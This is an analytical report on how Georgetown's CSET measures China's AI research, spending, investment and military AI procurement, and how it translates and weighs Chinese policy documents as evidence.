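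China published more AI papers than the United States, but American authors appeared on more of the most-cited tenth in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, which used data from 2017 to 2022. That advantage has since shrunk or disappeared. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), ranks China first in both citations and number of papers.

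| Measure | United States | China | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, whole counting, 2025 (Poleg) | – | About twice the US share | China |
| All AI papers, fractional counting, 2025 (Hung) | 12.0% | 35.9% | China |
| Most-cited 10% of AI papers, 2017–2022 (Emerging Technology Observatory) | 36% | 31% | United States |
| Share of AI citations, latest (Stanford HAI) | – | – | China |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | United States |

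It is less clear whether China leads among the most-cited papers. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, but the United States could still have produced more. The size of China's overall lead is also uncertain. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, from ciw.news, quotes the same Stanford report as putting China's share of AI publications at 17.8%, half of Hung's figure.

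Patents show a similar split between quantity and influence. China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, according to ciw.news, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. Patent records take especially long to reach the databases, so recent totals are too low.

The most serious problem with these rankings is that companies now do much of the important research and don't publish all of it. Stanford HAI credits industry with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and academia alone with one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest systems. CSET's corpus can't include research that companies never write up or don't publish, and it misses unpublished military research too. China leads in published AI research by most current counts, but officials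 can learn little from those counts about which country has the most capable systems. Counts of notable models are a closer measure of capability, although the research group Epoch AI picks those models by hand.

The Observatory cautions against using its counts to judge who is "ahead" or "behind". Headlines don't always include this warning. In 2024 Axios used the Observatory's paper counts for an article that, according to CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024), found that China had passed the United States as the leading producer of research in over half of AI's prominent fields.

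### Testing a claim about Beijing's budget

CSET's early work on AI spending began with an estimate that was circulating in Washington. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an Air Force general, estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that this was government money or that it would go to research, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020, which made the United States look far outspent.

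Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated what the Chinese government had actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. China publishes no such figure, so they started from the Ministry of Finance's totals for all research and worked out what share might have gone to AI:

1. The ministry reported $9.4 billion for basic research. A keyword search of grants from China's main funder of basic science put the AI share at 3.1%, while the funder's own figures gave 1.2% for AI, or 3.2% with automation. At 1% to 3%, basic AI research received $90 million to $290 million.
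2. Applied research and experimental development received $53.9 billion. Acharya and Arnold read 40 calls for proposals from one large program, covering 594 projects. By a strict standard 22 projects concerned AI, and by a generous one 85 did. After allowing for how the program divided its money, they settled on 3% to 10%, or $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion.
3. Another $44.8 billion of science spending had no line item. They supposed that as much as all of it might be military and that 60% of it was research, and applied an AI share of 1% to 10%. Military AI research then came to $2.7 billion at most.

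Acharya and Arnold estimated the total at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, but they rated this range "very low certainty" and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. They were much more confident that Beijing was not spending tens of billions a year.

CSET was unsure of its estimate of China's public spending on AI research but confident in ruling out larger figures, and the arithmetic supports that confidence. All of China's public research spending in 2018, including CSET's highest figure for the military, came to about $90 billion. China would have had to spend more than a fifth of that money on AI to reach even $20 billion, and over three-quarters to reach $70 billion. Nothing in CSET's samples came close to either share.

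Acharya and Arnold left government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies alongside private capital, out of their estimate of research spending. They argued that buying a stake in a company isn't research spending, and that these funds routinely raise far less than they announce. They identified 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and estimated that $2 billion to $8 billion at most had gone into AI businesses in 2018. Adding the top of that range to the top of the research estimate gives about $16 billion. A figure near that is probably a better upper limit for total state support for AI, but it is still well short of $70 billion. All these figures are for 2018 and don't measure what Beijing spends now.

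### Following private investment

The following year, CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* measured investment in privately held companies. It counted venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions, using deal records from the data companies Crunchbase and Refinitiv. AI companies attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, in more than 3,100 deals. American companies received $25.2 billion of it, or 64%, but made up only about 45% of the deals.

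The buyer or seller often keeps the price secret, especially in an acquisition. CSET estimated the missing prices and concluded that the American and world markets might be twice as large as the public figures indicated. It gave each finding a confidence level, and had moderate to high confidence that the United States had the largest market.

The study also showed that investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell almost to its 2015 level. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which presents the same research, says the boom prompted many of the media claims that China was outspending the United States.

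Another worry was that Chinese investors were gaining access to American technology by investing in the companies that develop it. They took part in only 2% of investments in American AI companies in 2019, down from 5% in 2016, and CSET found no sign that they favored companies relevant to defense when they invested abroad. CSET had only low to moderate confidence in its findings about which companies they chose, because it could count only investors whose names were public. The low share also offers limited reassurance to officials who screen foreign investments, since a single deal can transfer an important technology.

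The gap in private investment is much wider today. ciw.news reports Stanford's figures for 2025 as $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. But such figures leave out a lot. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, which uses CSET's data, excludes publicly traded companies, corporate research, government funding and the cost of data centers, so it doesn't count what Google or Alibaba spends on its own models. Since the Chinese state also invests through guidance funds, the 23 to 1 ratio in private money almost certainly overstates the difference in total resources.

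### The Emerging Technology Observatory

CSET puts much of this data online through the Observatory, so that officials and journalists can look up figures without commissioning a study. Its main tools measure quite different things:

- The Map of Science displays the research clusters. Users can filter them by subject, for example to find clusters with a lot of AI or robotics research.
- The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI papers, patents and private investment. It has the weaknesses of all three kinds of data, including the missing Chinese journals and the undisclosed deals.
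- PARAT, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, profiles companies, partly through their published AI research. A company that becomes more secretive may therefore seem to be doing less research when it is doing more.
- AGORA collects AI laws and other governance documents. In October 2026 the Observatory used it to examine American state laws on the most advanced AI systems. It is a record of what governments have written, and users have to look elsewhere for how well anyone enforces it.

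The Research Almanac gives totals by subject for papers and the organizations behind them. Other tools cover chip supply chains (the Supply Chain Explorer) and technical workers (PATHWISE).

CSET doesn't release the merged corpus because some of its data is commercially licensed. Outsiders therefore can't fully reproduce its counts from the raw records, but they can check much of the work using CSET's published code for removing duplicates and its open dataset of subject labels for papers in OpenAlex. CSET removed Web of Science as part of a move toward more open sources.

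Revisions can also change the published numbers. When CSET improved its matching of authors to institutions in 2025, it added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but some publication counts went down because the old affiliations had been wrong. A difference between figures published in 2023 and 2026 may therefore partly reflect changes in CSET's methods. Data for the most recent two years are also usually incomplete.

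### Project ATLAS

CSET's annual report for 2025 named Project ATLAS as the center's newest initiative. According to CSET's *Project Atlas*, the data team will use large language models to extract information from papers, describe research areas and predict which of them will grow. The project also covers improvements to the Map of Science and a Map of Patents, which has about 116,000 patent clusters. The Observatory was already using the Map of Patents in October 2026 to study robotics. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project, and Google is one of the companies whose research CSET tracks.

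CSET had tried the approach on a smaller scale in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on the development of large language models and on the design and manufacture of chips. The team prompted Gemini to summarize each paper's title and abstract in one sentence, then prompted it again to classify the paper from that summary. They needed far fewer hand-labeled examples than a conventional classifier would have required, because they used them only to write the prompts and check the results.

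CSET's Gemini-based method reached 88% precision and 100% recall for papers on language models. For chip papers it had 86% precision but 73% recall, so it missed about one in four. Perfect recall on a sample doesn't guarantee that Gemini will find every language-model paper in the corpus. CSET also ran Gemini only on papers that an older classifier had already marked as AI, so it couldn't find any that the older classifier had missed.

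Language models should make it much easier to add new subjects and to describe clusters in plain words. They may also help with papers in other languages, although the 2024 method still required an English title or abstract. They can't supply the Chinese journals that CSET has lost or the research that companies don't publish.

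## Translating Chinese documents and reading them as evidence

CSET's analysts can learn little from counts of papers and patents about what the Chinese government intends to do with AI, so they read what Chinese ministries, scientists and newspapers publish. Nearly all of it is in Chinese, which few US officials know. These open documents matter more as other sources disappear. In *Parsing China*, an interview with Kennelly, Tanner Greer, who directs another translation center, said that outsiders can't get into most Chinese archives, that officials no longer grant interviews, and that even visas are hard to get. According to The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*, Chinese security services have also destroyed the CIA's network of spies in the country.

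Beijing publishes some documents in English, but its translations aren't always reliable. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation* compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents with the official English and reported critical differences.

The US government once did much of this work through the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated enemy broadcasts during the Second World War. Chinascope reported that two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress proposed a new center on the same model in 2021. The bill did not pass, and CSET's translations fill part of the gap.

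### What CSET translates

Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst and translation manager, according to his staff profile (CSET, *Ben Murphy*). CSET has an in-house team and also hires outside firms, whose work Murphy edits. China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI+" policy on August 26, 2025, and CSET's English version (State Council 2025) is dated September 24, about four weeks later. The much longer 14th Five-Year Plan took two months to translate in 2021.

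CSET translates Chinese documents that it considers significant, and it also offers to translate for others on request. It has translated a local plan that it called one of the most detailed on military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. It has also translated a draft export control law, the budget of an office responsible for propaganda aimed at Chinese people abroad, and science ministry notices. For one notice, on a new group of AI experts, CSET added background on each member. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited some of the translations in its 2022 report.

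The number of translations CSET publishes each year is unclear. It reported 25 for 2023, but it seems to number its files sequentially, and the "AI+" policy is number 652. If the numbering began at 1 in 2019, the average is nearly 100 a year. Either CSET published many more translations in the early years or the numbers include some it never published.

### One phrase, two policies

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a promise to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase literally means "general artificial intelligence", but translators disagree about how to translate it.

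The phrase in China's five-year plan can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), as it was in a post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. On this reading, Beijing has adopted the goal of the leading American AI companies, which strengthens the case for tighter chip controls or a crash program to reach AGI first. A commenter objected that "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that is useful for many tasks, was a better translation. That reading would give the United States more reason to worry about how quickly Chinese companies put AI to work. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan as a whole in roughly this way, as putting widespread use of AI first.

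CSET researchers have given both readings. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the Chinese phrase referred to broadly capable AI, which might or might not match human intelligence. It rejected the term AGI as misleading, and CSET's translators cited it when they chose "general purpose AI" for *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the scientist Song-Chun Zhu. But in November 2025 Hannas and Chang told The Diplomat, in Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. Anyone who read only one of these publications would think the question was settled. Chinese usage may have changed after ChatGPT, which came out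 a few months after the 2022 report.

The rest of the plan's sentence is more helpful than the disputed phrase. The verb is only "explore", and the same sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but suggests that Beijing may be reluctant to base its strategy on a contested concept. The claim to be first is doubtful, because the consultancy Sinolytics found AGI theory listed as a research topic in China's national AI plan of 2017. The sentence is good evidence that the state wants more general AI systems, but it doesn't show that the state has decided to reach human-level AI before the United States.

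*Anquan* is also hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese policy on AI *anquan* may be about preventing accidents, keeping political control, or both. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Chinese government's early concern with the *anquan* of language models came partly from the difficulty of censoring them.

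### What a document can prove

Even when a translation is perfect, how much weight to give the text depends mostly on who issued it and with what authority.

| Kind of document | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | What officials or companies must do | How strictly anyone enforces it |
| Plan | Priorities, and where money is likely to go | Results |
| Scholar's opinion | What one person believes or wants | Government policy |
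| Propaganda | What the Party wants readers to believe | Whether it is true |

A draft law is not binding, and the Communist Party's leaders issue a proposal for each five-year plan months before the state adopts the plan itself. CSET translated the latest of these proposals under the title *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. Articles in state newspapers can also be useful evidence. In 2018 the state-run Science and Technology Daily described 35 technologies for which China depended on imports, and CSET published the series in English in 2022. An official newspaper has little reason to invent weaknesses, so these admissions are more believable than boasts would be, although some of the experts it relied on may have wanted more money for their fields.

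The hardest texts to interpret are by officials writing under their own names. A famous example is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, two colonels in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It discusses how a country might fight a stronger one with financial attacks, hacking and other means besides ordinary weapons. An American publisher later sold a translation with the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America". But colonels have no authority to adopt a national plan, and the book alone proves only that these two held these views and were free to publish them. Showing that the ideas were state policy would require finding them in orders, doctrine or budgets.

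Zhu's case is more closely related to AI and less clear-cut. He directs the state-funded Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national political advisory body. He argues that making language models larger will never produce general AI. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI. Four of the five items in one section concerned large language models, and the fifth called for exploring new paths such as robots and brain-inspired systems, much as Zhu would like. The city was adding his approach to the one he rejects, so an analyst who presented Zhu's view as Chinese policy would be mostly wrong.

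Sometimes an opinion later becomes a rule. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) describes a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrets agency, which warned that foreigners could combine harmless public data to learn sensitive information. The State Council adopted this concern in a 2022 policy document, and four government and Party bodies wrote it into regulations in 2024. In 2018 the analysis was weak evidence of policy but a useful early warning, particularly because it was on the agency's website.

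### How China collects foreign technology

Hannas and Chang have spent much of their time at CSET studying how China acquires technology from abroad. *China Access To Foreign Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) traces the effort back to shortly after the People's Republic was founded in 1949. China sends students abroad, invites foreign experts and uses "cooperation societies" around the world to pass on ideas and recruit talent. It also monitors the world's scientific literature around the clock. China aimed to skip much of the basic research that other countries had already done.

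A later CSET study focused on the literature monitoring, which China began to regulate by statute in 1958 and which helped it develop nuclear weapons. The study put the workforce at about 100,000, while a CSET policy memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, gives more than 60,000. The larger number includes field operatives and the smaller covers collectors and analysts, which may explain some of the difference. According to the study, Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting.

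Chhabra and colleagues want the United States to build its own version. They note that the American share of the world's research has fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than one-third, so much more important work now happens abroad. Their proposed center would collect and analyze open material on foreign science full-time. It would be independent, like the National Science Foundation, because intelligence agencies have neglected open sources for decades and face legal limits on sharing what they find. Its analysts would help decide where to invest in research, which international partnerships to pursue, and how to detect unwanted technology transfer. Hannas told House lawmakers in 2023 that existing American efforts were "frankly pathetic", The Washington Times (2023) reported.

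The main objection is that this work can make ordinary scientific exchange look suspicious. Hannas and Chang's list of channels includes students, visiting experts and professional societies, which are also part of how science normally works. Simon and Wagner (2025) argue that open exchange gave the United States a strategic advantage for decades because the country was the hub of global research. The Quincy Institute warns against overly broad barriers to cooperation with China, though it acknowledges that China's political controls and data rules already discourage foreign researchers.

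CSET's staff have answers to some of this. In CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China’s Spy Tactics*, Hannas calls the gathering of open-source material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort, and he wants his own country to copy it. Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, argued in 2021 that the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, was counterproductive to American innovation. These replies show that CSET doesn't treat all exchange as theft. They don't solve the practical problem that a description of a system can't tell a university which of its visiting scholars, if any, is working for it. (Limits on Chinese students raise the same difficulty.)

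### Several routes to general AI

In three 2025 reports, Hannas, Chang and their coauthors argued that China is pursuing general AI by several routes while American companies bet mostly on large language models. They warned that the United States could fall behind if that bet fails.

The January report, on Chinese critics of language models, collected the views of prominent scientists and checked whether Chinese researchers were publishing on the same problems. CSET found 78 papers by searching for general AI together with language models, discarded 15 as off topic, and listed 24 of the rest as examples. Several of the scientists who criticized language models in public had also written papers on the list, so they were researching the problems as well as talking about them. But a search like this can't show how common such work is in China, and CSET didn't run the same search for the United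 States. It acknowledged that Western scientists make similar criticisms. Language models have also become far better at reasoning since January 2025, which weakens the report's suggestion that they may be a dead end.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) describes a "social simulator" that Zhu and his colleagues are building in Wuhan. It is meant to model a society of millions of people, help officials govern, and let AI learn from human activity until it develops general intelligence. Most of the details come from the developers, who have good reason to make the project sound important. The report cites a funding guide from China's main funder of basic science as confirmation of state backing. The quoted passage invites proposals for realistic simulations with many AI agents, but it mentions neither Wuhan nor the simulator. The passage is better evidence that the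 state will fund this kind of research than that it has endorsed this project as a path to AGI.

The December report has the strongest documentary support. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists about two years of government plans and events concerning embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through robots, vehicles or simulations. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 called for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), and the premier included embodied AI in his 2025 report to the legislature. Other researchers confirm the push but are more cautious about its purpose. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the perceived benefits. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) say in *Embodied AI* that the technology could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI. A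 government that wanted robots only to replace a shrinking workforce might issue many of the same plans.

Critics say that reports like these mistake ambition for ability. CSET had earlier tried to answer this objection by checking Chinese claims against papers published between 2018 and 2022. Most of the papers were on routine applications, but CSET found enough work on possible precursors of AGI to call the claims genuine. This check is a fair test of effort, though a paper on a precursor is a long way from a working system. The December report accordingly advises the US government and its allies to "benchmark" China's claims.

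Other critics share ÓhÉigeartaigh's doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI, as in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing both. Part of its evidence is a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The speech is much stronger evidence about Alibaba than about the Party. These documents support CSET's claim that China has several state-supported lines of research on general AI, but they leave open how much the leadership cares about reaching AGI first.

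Selection bias is a problem for all of this work, because analysts who look for alarming texts in a country as large as China will always find some. CSET's staff made a similar point in Time, recalling that a narrow set of data about aluminum tubes helped inflate the apparent threat before the Iraq War. CSET has some safeguards. Helen Toner acted as a designated critic for the January report, and two outside experts reviewed it. Publishing full translations also lets readers check whether a quotation is typical of the document, although they can't see what CSET chose not to translate.

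### Working with fewer sources

China has made these checks harder. The financial data provider Wind began cutting off foreigners in 2022. In March 2023, CSET began having trouble with China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the database now missing from its paper counts. That database holds an estimated 95% of academic literature in Chinese, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that from April 2023 the company database Qichacha required a Chinese phone number, and its competitor Tianyancha could be opened only from internet addresses in mainland China. MERICS (2024) reported that China's highest court had cut the number of verdicts it published by 63%.

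CSET's own work may have contributed to the restrictions. CSET's *Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* acknowledges a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing imposed them partly because it was alarmed by studies from American think tanks, including CSET. The 2018 warning on the secrets agency's website suggests that officials were worried before CSET existed.

Chinese government websites are unreliable too. Brussee tried to open all 13,508 of them through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were unreachable from abroad. Only about 10% were clearly blocking foreigners, and most of the other failures seemed to come from poor networks, so a page that won't load is not necessarily secret. The deliberate blocking was concentrated in certain provinces and cities, so local plans, which contain much of the detail, are likely to be the hardest to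 reach.

National plans and speeches are still easy to find, because the Chinese government wants people to read them. Foreigners have lost access to much of the material that could show whether anyone carried the plans out, such as company records, dissertations and court cases. This makes it easier to mistake aims for results. In Time, CSET's staff argued that the restrictions would hurt China too, since foreign analysts with less evidence may assume the worst.

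CSET saves archived copies of the Chinese originals, a sensible precaution because Chinese authorities have removed documents about Xinjiang and reposted them without the sensitive parts. Its analysts have also found records of how officials spend money, including thousands of PLA purchasing documents.

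## What purchase records show about AI in the Chinese military

Since 2021, CSET's analysts have studied thousands of notices in which the PLA asks for AI products or announces who will supply them. They use the notices to judge what the PLA wants from AI and whether military-civil fusion is working, because purchases, unlike plans and speeches, require the PLA to spend money.

### What would count as military-civil fusion

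*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) says that Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. An older policy, which Deng Xiaoping began in 1978, had encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion goes further and aims to join the defense and civilian sectors, so that the PLA can use civilian technology and civilian companies can compete for defense contracts. Officials have used the term less in public recently, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals haven't changed.

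Growing numbers of companies and universities with no defense background selling the PLA things made for military use, since Beijing opened procurement to them, would suggest that the policy works. Purchases from private companies alone don't show this, since the US military buys from them too. If established suppliers kept most of the money, or the new suppliers turned out to be state-owned, that would be evidence against the policy.

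### What the notices contain

The PLA publishes different notices at different stages of a purchase. A tender, or request for proposals, describes something a unit wants and invites suppliers to offer it. An award notice names the product and the winner, usually gives the price, and in a competitive purchase lists up to three bidders. Neither shows whether the supplier delivered the product or whether the product worked.

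*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 purchase notices from April to November 2020. State-owned arms makers, which also buy parts and software, published many of them. About a quarter of the notices were marked confidential or secret, and the main analysis covers only public awards. The most expensive AI projects are probably among the classified ones. A company that does well on a public contract may later be invited to do more work without a public tender.

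### The purchases of 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of 18,354 public equipment awards for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They found 523 matches and discarded 180. The Chinese word for "learning", for instance, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. Of the remaining 343 contracts, which made up 1.9% of the public awards, 121 were for autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence and surveillance, but only 15 were for command and control.

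According to CSET, 166 of the 273 suppliers it could identify were private companies, and two-thirds of those had been founded since 2010. Just 8% of the 273 appeared on American sanctions or export-control lists.

The best-known and shakiest number from this research is Fedasiuk and colleagues' estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The 205 contracts with a stated price averaged only $240,000. At that average, all 343 would come to about $80 million for eight months. Applying the 1.9% share to the PLA's whole equipment budget of about $86 billion gives $1.6 billion, but 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, and the budget also pays for ships and aircraft. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their figure a floor because it leaves out research and secret projects. It is a floor only if AI contracts are about as large as other contracts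 or if the missing projects make up the difference, and the public notices don't show whether either is true.

Outsiders can at least check the sample, because CSET published all 343 notices as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined the chips in these systems. It found 24 public contracts from 2020 that identified 97 AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI needs. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them. CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The sample is tiny, and Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) made it sound larger by reporting 97 public purchase records rather than 24 contracts.

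The PLA usually obtained the chips from Chinese intermediaries. Fedasiuk and colleagues had already described how such a business can work. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, a company on no American sanctions list, won a contract in August 2020 to supply sensor equipment to one of China's main missile makers. A Chinese business directory describes the company as mainly a distributor of foreign instruments, including American ones, so the missile maker was probably getting foreign parts.

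### How one award becomes a finding

The 2025 study is much larger. McFaul and colleagues used 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. One of them announced that East China Normal University, a civilian university in Shanghai, had won a contract for "Semantic Modeling Software for Navigation Environment of Unmanned Platforms and Platform Modification Materials". CSET's method would have handled it like this:

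1. The Chinese word for "unmanned" is on a long list of search terms, so the notice went into the pool of candidates.
2. CSET compared the title with two more lists. "Software" is on the list of words that mark a notice as AI-related. But the word for "modification" can also mean "renovation", and it is on the list of words that mark a notice as unrelated to AI. The title therefore matched both lists.
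3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged separately whether the notice fit CSET's definition of AI-related. Where the model and the keywords disagreed, a person decided.
4. The model extracted the winner's name, and the analysts classed the university as a research institution. They also looked it up in a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates its defense ties as low-risk.

The contract is one of the examples behind the finding that universities without prominent military links supply the PLA with AI for military use. McFaul and colleagues suggest that "semantic modeling" may mean building a map on which a robot can tell a road from a wall. Such a map would help a delivery robot as well as a military vehicle. The contract's title doesn't mention a military purpose, but it is reasonable to infer one from the buyer.

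The example also shows how broad the term "AI-related" is. The AI list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "analysis", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI systems or data collection. McFaul and colleagues checked some of the model's work by hand but did not publish an error rate, as CSET's data team did for its classifiers of research papers.

### Who wins the contracts

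McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. They called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it reported no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
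| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the disclosed money, and 11 of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or defense-affiliated research institutions. Military-civil fusion therefore appears to be doing well by number of contracts, but the old arms makers still dominate by value.

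The label "nontraditional" can also be misleading. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. Its founder had helped design fighter jets at a state-owned institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. Tengden is good evidence that Beijing can create new arms suppliers, but a poor example of a civilian company moving into defense. The vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners.

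It is even harder to show that the policy caused any of this. The nontraditional vendors include 73 companies founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion, but those were also boom years for Chinese technology. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the study gives the increase as 16%. The count measures how much AI the PLA buys in public, and doesn't show that the newcomers' share grew. Comparing the results with 2020 doesn't help much either, because the 2021 study included suppliers with a single contract and defined private companies differently.

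McFaul and colleagues say they can't tell whether the policy is responsible, and wrote that their findings "could indicate" some success in fostering competition. Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* omitted those two words and quoted the rest as an unqualified statement that China had succeeded. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* went further and called military-civil fusion "a full-scale armament policy", though it reported that state-owned groups still dominated contract value.

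The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had raised the same concern a year before the study. Its September 2024 report criticized federally funded research with Chinese institutions tied to the military, and named Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities. The University of Michigan and Berkeley then ended partnerships with them. CSET's data added evidence for the committee's concern, since Shanghai Jiao Tong had won 15 of the contracts and Tsinghua seven. But McFaul and colleagues warned that blanket restrictions could disrupt productive research. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Bresnick telling a reporter that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

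### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests for proposals rather than contract awards. They selected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 by the same method and translated them with GPT-4.1 mini. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

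The requests are specific. One unit wanted a system for making deepfakes, with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests concerned finding submarines or tracking satellites, areas in which the United States has an advantage. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many prototypes. Yet many requests excluded companies less than three years old, which is at odds with seeking new ideas.

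Probasco and colleagues didn't count the requests by purpose because many were too vague or covered several purposes. This is a fair reason, but without a count, "many requests" could mean 30 or 3,000, and readers can't make a comparison with 2020, when command and control made up only 4% of AI contracts. The team also withheld references to the original documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, and invited readers to contact them with questions. Readers therefore mostly have to trust the team's account, unlike readers of CSET's published translations.

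Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give the share of requests that succeeded, because CSET didn't match the two sets and a single purchase may produce several notices before the award.

### From a request to a capability

Purchases of American chips are the best test of whether the PLA gets what it asks for, because US rules are meant to stop many of these purchases. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to use with Chinese language models. They published the article in April 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss tighter controls.

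The article has a section headed "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", but all the examples in it are requests. Units also asked for systems that use models from companies such as DeepSeek, and from this McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying" those models. They were more careful two months earlier in the wish-list study, where they and Probasco wrote that requests don't show whether the PLA adopted anything workable. The stronger claims may be true, but they need more evidence than the article gives.

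Some of that evidence came from elsewhere. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its researchers examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named particular chips. Nvidia's A100, banned from export to China in 2022, appeared in 177. Some tenders failed and suppliers were short, so the PLA didn't always get what it wanted. The researchers also found awards, including about $2.8 million for computing time on hardware in a commercial data center, which a military user can use without taking delivery of a chip. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

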